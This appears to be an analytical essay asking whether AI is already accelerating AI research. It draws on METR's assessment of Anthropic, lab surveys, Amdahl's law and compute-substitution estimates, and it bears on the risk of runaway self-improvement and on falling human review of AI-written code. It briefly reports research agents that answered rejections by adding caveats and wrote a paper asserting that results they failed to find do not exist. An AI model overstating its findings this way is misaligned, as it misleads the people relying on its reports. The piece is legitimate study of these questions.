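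The two companies surveyed different people about different systems, so the answers don't strictly conflict. But people probably think harder when asked what they would give up than when asked for a multiple. The 1.7 figure also assumes that the amount of work done is proportional to headcount. If people in large teams work less efficiently, losing 40% of the staff reduces the work done by less than 40%, and the multiplier is below 1.7.

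According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers also said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. If an engineer does as much work as a researcher, that choice suggests a multiplier of at least two. Researchers' answers evidently depend a lot on how the question is asked.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they said that people came up with all the main ideas and AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Codex's contribution to the ideas was small, but a year of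 task-speed measurements could have missed it entirely.

### How much work goes to AI

Usage figures are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In October it was running 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400.

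An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem, and a slower agent adds more. EconoTimes notes that spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models. OpenAI found that its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had much more computing power by then. Perhaps the most convincing sign that AI is helping is that researchers have been posting fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and fewer of them have been coming to several teams' troubleshooting office hours. One team has dropped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements.

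In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more systematic measure of AI's share of the work, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

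According to the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July 2026, which it sorted into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

So Anthropic's own models both gathered the evidence and assigned the ratings. The cut-off between levels can also exaggerate a change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have pushed a quarter of the work past the cut-off by August. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the labour multiplier would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, assuming the percentages reflect human working time. It could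 be higher, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or lower, because people still have to supervise.

### Which figures test Christiano's claim

Christiano's first claim, that precursors speed up AI research, requires a progress multiplier well above one. No figure here measures that multiplier, but evidence about the labour multiplier can still count against the claim, because AI can hardly speed up progress by helping with research if it doesn't help researchers get more done. METR's 2025 trial did count against the claim for one kind of software work at that time. The later trial and the staff surveys suggest that the labour multiplier is now above one, and perhaps near two at the leading laboratories. That estimate is based mostly on the surveys, which are weaker evidence than the trials.

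OpenAI's success rates give some support to the premise that AI becomes useful gradually. Agents that finish a quarter of one kind of task and four fifths of another look more like Christiano's precursors than like a machine that does nothing until it is complete, though two points in time can't show that the rise was smooth. Usage and Anthropic's index strongly support the other premise, that people use AI for research as it becomes useful. The 52-fold gain on training code shows a new ability but doesn't test the premise about use or the claim itself.

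OpenAI expects bottlenecks to make overall progress lag behind its own measures of research activity. METR's assessment of Anthropic's overall pace, which Rodriguez summarizes as about twice that of a year earlier, is therefore a more direct test of the claim than any measurement of tasks.

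## Measuring whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, and why

Overall AI progress is evidence for Christiano's view only if AI is improving faster than it used to and AI's own help is the reason. Suppose the bakery's recipe improves twice as fast this year as it did last year. If the owner also bought a second oven, hired a better baker or found an excellent cookbook, the mixer may have contributed little. In an AI laboratory, the speedup could instead come from more computing power, more staff, more data, or one good idea about how to train models.

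Researchers can only estimate the progress multiplier by comparing the present with the past and trying to allow for everything else that has changed. They cannot measure it directly, because that would require observing the same laboratory without AI's help. The most thorough attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and covers a single company.

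### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them data on the main stages of training and the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of the speed-up. METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

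The main evidence that METR could publish is a graph of Claude models' scores over time on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, works with a slope of 29 points a year for the recent trend. That implies about 15 points a year before October 2025, so Anthropic has gained in one year roughly what it used to gain in two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR making the same comparison: the past year brought about as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

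METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the 1.9 estimate. Most people on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a judgement based on everything they saw, whereas the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index scores. Team members still disagree about this judgement.

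The result was unexpected. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so something else would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. A finding that contradicts the investigators' expectations deserves a little more trust than one that confirms them, though this doesn't make the data any better.

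### How firm the doubling is

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with certain models left out. Rodriguez writes that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. Lorica, however, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories.

The choice of benchmarks matters because an index like this has no natural unit. Ten points near the top of the scale may represent more or less real improvement than ten points near the bottom. If the same improvement earns more points near the top, steady progress will look like acceleration. Trying other benchmarks is one way to check for this. Some analyses showed hardly any speed-up, and that is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which is calculated as if the index's scale were correct.

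The estimated speed-up depends just as much on the baseline pace. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace then was 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year is a 1.45-fold speed-up rather than 1.9-fold.

Anthropic's speed-up is smaller when measured against its rivals than against its own past. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was catching up, the speed-up is real but is weaker evidence that AI helped, since a laboratory that is behind can adopt methods that others have already found. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check METR's result against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

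All these estimates concern tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe METR's worry that the acceleration might be limited to work that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" work. Naam gives some reason to share this worry, finding that from June to October the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Naam's data come from a different company and progress can accelerate while still falling short of a forecast. But it makes assuming that twice the progress on benchmarks means twice the progress in doing research riskier.

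Benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez mentions METR's example of mathematics, where AI's test scores have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Newer measurements have not settled the matter. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But much of the case for a doubling depends on the scores of unreleased models, which tests of public models can't check.

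### One jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this jump could explain much of the apparent acceleration. The jump was big. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that would take a person 87 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly before.

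A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory's scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and in April an unusually large training run adds 7 points at once. From the October before the jump to the October after it, the scores rise by 22 points, about 1.5 times the usual amount. But the researchers are working no faster than before, and after April the scores go back to rising at 15 points a year.

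The relevant evidence is therefore the models that came after the jump. From April to October, a laboratory on the old slope would gain about 7.5 points, and one on the new slope about 14.5. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from public models alone that the only change was a one-time jump at Mythos.

But METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Their scores are too high to be explained by a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR's estimate is 1.9, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the system card (the technical report on a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, because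 of newer, unreleased models.

So a jump plus a smaller acceleration fits the data well, while a jump alone looks wrong. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, the data matched a later slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Ord's version gives a ratio of about 1.4.

Some of the unreleased models may also not be independent observations. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and inferred that they are different versions of the same underlying systems. dprkay also assumes that Model 4 belongs to the larger Mythos family, partly because it scores so well. With so few points, moving one or two changes the slope a good deal.

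The published graph alone seems to support a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 about as well as one of 1.9. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are the only part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is reasonable, but readers can't see the evidence it depends on. Even Ord's figure is higher than the speed-up Greenblatt had expected for the whole year.

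### Why Anthropic sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, but growth by the same percentage each year should add about the same number of points each year. The old slope already includes that contribution, so compute could explain a steeper slope only if its growth had sped up.

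More staff, new data or a research breakthrough are harder to rule out. By Rodriguez's summary, METR thinks these could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

Public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research includes reports from Anthropic's staff that it has sped up their work a lot, although METR considers the informal polls, which gave figures as high as 12 times, very weak evidence. One researcher said they had found promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". There are also early signs of Claude doing research by itself in several parts of the training process.

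The timing of the speedup is weaker evidence that AI caused it than Rodriguez suggests. Rodriguez says the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But a model that starts helping researchers in October can only improve models that finish training later, often months later. If the slope really changed in October, something else must have started the change, which agrees with METR's view of late 2025.

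METR's 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the whole pace. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level. The progress multiplier is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table below shows the same calculation for other figures.

| New pace relative to old | Multiplier if AI caused all of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused 50% |
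|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

These multipliers are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025. Even so, getting the cause right matters as much as getting the trend right, because a doubled pace with half of the increase due to AI gives about the same multiplier as a 1.4-fold pace with nearly all of the increase due to AI.

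Public evidence is most limited on the cause of any speedup. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to combine it, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

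ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. We can't infer the cause from his reply, because rivals could use either a list of better training methods or a description of how Anthropic organizes its research around Claude.

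#### An idea that arrived late

The best public alternative comes from a November comment by the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Nobody attributes that speed-up to AI doing AI research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

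Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this account of 2024. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 change happened mostly at OpenAI, which was ahead of the others for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, perhaps Anthropic just got large-scale reasoning training to work a year later than OpenAI.

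This is a strong objection, because it also undermines the argument that one breakthrough can't explain a lasting acceleration. The industry's faster trend has lasted since 2024, and Epoch attributes its start to one new kind of model. METR's finding about computing power doesn't clearly rule out this explanation either, because a company could move more of its computing power into reinforcement learning while its total grew no faster than before. But METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so it presumably considered an explanation like this one.

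Future scores should help separate the two explanations. The new slope should stay roughly constant, as it did after 2024, if one idea is responsible, but should keep getting steeper if AI's help is responsible, because better models help more. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and lists this among the reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration.

#### The rest of the industry

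According to Epoch's figures to September 2026, the industry's best ECI score has risen steadily since 2024, by about 14 points a year. If AI's help had doubled the pace of progress at every leading laboratory over the past year, the score would probably have started to rise faster.

Anthropic's progress could have sped up even though the industry's has held steady. Epoch's trend line depends on released models, so it misses any that laboratories are keeping internal. A company that is behind can also double its rate of improvement without affecting the industry's best score until it takes the lead. But if Anthropic is now in front and keeps gaining 29 points a year, and if its index uses roughly the same scale as Epoch's, Epoch's line will have to steepen soon.

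Conversely, the industry can speed up even if none of its companies does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies he counted grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

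For now, the evidence for a doubling comes from one company. A multiplier of 1.7 at Anthropic would not mean that AI is speeding up the whole field by the same amount.

### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public position has changed a lot during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and complained that its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. Christiano's claim is about this period before full automation.

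By July, Anthropic had a threshold for it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models become more capable, now defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI was contributing much to AI research.
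- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Before its models reach this point, Anthropic plans to make them much harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, which is only just under 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

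In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card later raised the figure to about 1.7. The figures of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are estimates of much the same trend, and the last includes models that the earlier ones didn't, so the increase doesn't show that research is getting faster every month.

Anthropic then had to describe the matter to investors. It filed publicly for a share offering on 26 October, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026). On 6 November, Cotra quoted a statement in the filing that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez says that Anthropic agrees in a newer version of the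 filing, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

This admission is useful evidence, since crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive precautions. But a company about to sell shares may also benefit from seeming to move fast. The policy also requires only that Anthropic *expect* a doubling *plausibly* due to AI. That is a sensible standard for a warning, because waiting for proof could take too long, but meeting it does not prove that the progress multiplier has reached two.

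### What a doubling would mean for the dispute

METR's central estimate is close to the doubling that Christiano expected before full automation. Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. If most of the doubling is due to AI, then AI that falls short of full automation has sped up AI research a great deal. Even a multiplier of 1.3 would be hard to reconcile with the idea that weaker systems are useless until the final component is added.

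This counts against that idea more than against Yudkowsky's point that the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement may be very short. METR may have found roughly when the doubling happened, but that doesn't tell us how long the next stage will last. Its staff found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but they have little confidence in this because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. METR also can't rule out progress becoming much faster within six months.

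On Christiano's tentative schedule, research would double in speed again about six months after the first doubling. If the first doubling came in October 2026, Anthropic's models should be improving at around four times the old rate by April 2027. If they were still improving at close to twice the old rate by then, that would suggest that his schedule was too fast or that the first doubling had a different cause.

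If Mythos Preview brought many months of progress in a single training run, that helps Yudkowsky's case, because it means the steps between models can be large even while the average pace changes gradually. A laboratory could then go from a useful assistant to something far more capable in one step, without ever building the intermediate system that Christiano expects to do much of the work of speeding up AI research.

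## Checking whether unfinished capabilities help research

Yudkowsky's reply about unfinished capabilities implies that an intermediate system might do little for research even if somebody built it. He thinks an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later AI may have hardly any of the later one's effect. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. He added that the Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

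His main example is human evolution. Natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, yet it turned something like a chimpanzee into an animal that could learn metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, none of which had helped its ancestors survive. So a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. If doing AI research well depends on a change like that, an AI without it could learn many separate research skills and still make no progress in the research.

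### An engine with a missing part

In a comment on the transcript, a reader of the forum LessWrong compared Yudkowsky's idea of AI to a steam locomotive with a part missing. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h until somebody fits the part, and then it accelerates to 100 km/h. In this analogy, Christiano asks when the locomotive will travel at 20 km/h, but it does so only for a moment as it accelerates.

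Another commenter replied that history favours Christiano. The earliest steam engines lacked key insights and wasted most of their fuel, but they could pump water. The design improved from Savery's to Newcomen's to Watt's, and it took a long time before an engine could move its own weight. Someone defended Yudkowsky in a further comment, arguing that the first powerful AIs may well look pathetic next to later ones, as the first atomic bombs did, but that we can't infer from this how powerful they will be in absolute terms.

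AI developers build whatever they can get to work now, much as Savery and Newcomen designed engines to work without the parts they didn't have. The locomotive is a less apt comparison because it is a finished machine with a part taken out. But neither comparison includes people who do the missing part's job. If a driver could work the missing valve by hand, the locomotive would run, though only as fast as the driver's hands allowed. Researchers who use AI agents are in roughly the driver's position, and simple arithmetic shows how much the agents can help them.

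### How much partial automation helps

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes a share *f* of that work instant. People still have 100 × (1 − *f*) hours to do, so the project goes

1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Automating 50% of the work doubles the speed, 90% makes it ten times as fast, and 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. These are labour multipliers, so they don't yet allow for the bakery's oven.

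Halving the work that still needs people always doubles the speed, whether that work falls from 100 hours to 50 or from two hours to one. Christiano can therefore point out that the multiplier reaches two while half of the work still needs people, and Yudkowsky that the first 90% of the work takes it from one to ten while the next 9% takes it from ten to a hundred. Both are right, so a lot depends on how quickly the remaining work halves.

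Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates this from AI's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete with a 50% success rate. He calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. By METR's figures, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI would become able to do over 90% of the remaining work within a year. That looks far too fast, given that OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Tadepalli took the spread of task lengths from 96 of METR's test tasks, and real research presumably contains more long, untidy work.

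Amdahl's law also assumes unlimited AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, total research can't exceed what the people and the AIs could do combined. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run three AI workers per researcher, each as productive as a person on the tasks it can do. Automating half of the work doubles research, and automating three quarters quadruples it. Beyond that, more automation adds nothing until the laboratory can run more AIs or more efficient ones. Automating the last tasks can produce a big jump only if the laboratory already has far more AI labour than it can use.

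Running more copies of an AI also can't make up for an ability it lacks. Tadepalli notes that the standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

The law may understate the gain because it assumes that research needs all its parts in fixed proportions. A researcher with unlimited free code might run a hundred crude analyses in place of one clever one. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how far one kind of research work can replace another, automating half of the work would allow up to about six times as much research, rather than twice as much.

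### Whether people hold everything up at the end

In a 2018 essay, Christiano responds to the worry that the last few per cent of work AI can't do will hold everything up. He expects people to move to whatever work remains, and developers to build tools for it. He argues that by the time AI replaces people completely, people will have been "modestly improving output" rather than acting as a bottleneck.

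Suppose AI has made 90 of a project's 100 hours instant, and people do the other ten. An AI that would need 40 hours for that remaining work is no help with it. Later versions need 20 hours, then 12, then nine, and the laboratory hands over the work somewhere between 12 and nine. Just before the handover, using people instead of the AI saves only about two hours, so replacing them causes no jump in speed.

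People moving to the remaining work does little to support Christiano's answer, because Amdahl's law already assumes that they do. His answer depends on AI doing the last part badly before doing it well. If AI instead goes in one step from never managing the last part to finishing it in six minutes, a ten-hour project becomes a six-minute one, which is a hundredfold speedup.

Sudden gains also matter more as research nears full automation, because averaging over tasks smooths progress only while many tasks still need people. If research consisted of 100 equal tasks, automating one more would speed up the whole by about 2% when 50 still needed people, but would double the speed when only two did.

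Developers can only work towards usefulness if they can tell when a tool has become more useful. They can time a piece of code or count the tests it passes, but it may take months to find out whether abandoning a line of research was wise. If the last part of research to be automated is also the part that nobody can grade, there is less reason to expect steady progress on it.

### How far labour can replace computing power

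A labour multiplier of ten doesn't make AI improve ten times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A simple assumption is that the pace of progress depends equally on labour and compute, with an exponent of one half on each:

pace = √(labour × compute).

With compute fixed, twice the progress takes four times the labour, and ten times the progress takes a hundred times the labour.

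The formula with exponents of one half assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly one. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and extra labour is useless without extra compute. When it is well above one, more thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments.

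Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, that suggests they can easily replace one with the other.

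Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 with this method. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

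The table combines both results with Amdahl's law. It holds compute fixed and, for illustration, gives labour and compute equal weight at the start.

| Share of work made instant | Labour multiplier | Progress, elasticity 2.58 | Progress, elasticity 1 | Progress, elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 35 | 10 | 1 |

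A laboratory that automates 99% of its research might improve its AI 35 times as fast, or no faster. The two estimates are much closer at 50% automation, so uncertainty about compute affects forecasts of a takeoff far more than it affects estimates of how much weaker AI helps now.

Neither estimate is solid, because both rely on only 27 yearly observations and on wage data that include a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, and they applied it to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. But if the first estimate were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

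Later work hasn't resolved this. Tadepalli leaves compute for experiments out of his model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list this compute as one of several possible bottlenecks and ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending. Publishing those figures would be an easy way to replace the weakest number in the 2025 estimates.

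METR's findings at Anthropic give some indirect evidence. If AI has raised the pace of progress there by a factor of 1.7, extra labour must be of some use even without extra compute, at least for now. A defender of the zero estimate could reply that Anthropic used to be short of labour rather than compute, in which case the gains should stop once compute becomes scarcer than labour.

### From the progress multiplier back to labour

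With exponents of one half, a progress multiplier of 1.7 corresponds to a labour multiplier of about 2.9. The median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was about four, which as a labour multiplier would double progress.

Other estimates are much higher. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) reports that Cotra thinks AI has made research work at Anthropic about ten times as fast. Linch argues that for AI to double overall progress, it must have much more than doubled the speed of research work, since it doesn't directly supply more chips or data. The argument is sound, but how much more depends entirely on labour's exponent, the power to which labour is raised in calculating progress. That exponent is 0.5 if doubling progress takes four times the labour, and 0.3 if it takes ten times. No public measurement of the labour multiplier or the exponent is good enough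 to choose between these cases, so it would be a mistake to treat the tenfold figure as a finding.

A low exponent would partly support Christiano's view and partly weaken it. By the time AI had doubled the pace of research, it would already be doing most of the work, and the same laboratory would need another tenfold rise in labour to double its pace again.

### What agents lack when they work alone

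In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents spend six days on the questions of two unpublished AI papers, with nobody there to make up for the abilities the agents lacked. Each agent had $3,000 worth of model use, plus graphics processors for experiments. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the tables of data that a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from.

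The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, and scored them two and one out of six.

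The agents mostly went wrong in choosing what to do next. The agent on the personas paper planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. It had about 110 hours left, but it never changed course and wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to find didn't exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

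As an independent researcher, this system was close to Yudkowsky's engine: it had most of the parts but produced only a few minor findings that interested the authors. However, the test deliberately excluded a supervisor, who might have pointed out on the first evening that the dataset was too small. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. If engineering makes up 70% of the work on such a paper and a person does the rest, then by Amdahl's law a system that scores one out of six when working alone could still speed up the work by as much as 3.3 times.

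Kirgis and colleagues also offer a little evidence on whether judgement improves gradually, as Christiano's argument requires. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning produced much worse literature reviews and writing. In a rerun of one paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. But GPT-5.6 Sol then spent its whole model budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways. Despite these improvements, none of the agents got noticeably better at giving up a bad plan and starting again.

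The AI reviewers may matter more in the long run. If a model can reliably recognize poor research, developers can use its verdicts to grade agents' judgement and train them. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They also concede that much of the progress at leading laboratories might come from optimizing well-defined measures, in which case the skill their agents lacked would matter less.

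### Where the extra code goes

Ordinary software companies show what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a process and people still do the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI, though developers chose when and how much to use it.

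The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%.

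This is a useful test of Christiano's argument about removing people. If human reviewers had been essential, the code should have got visibly worse, but the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same. That fits the idea that reviewers had improved the code only modestly. Such counts miss security holes, though, and code can become hard to maintain long before anyone undoes it, so the result isn't proof.

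Similar changes are under way at organizations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 of them and generally finds less human review where there are more signs of automation, though the overall difference is small. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap. Comments have fallen much further, to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on the others.

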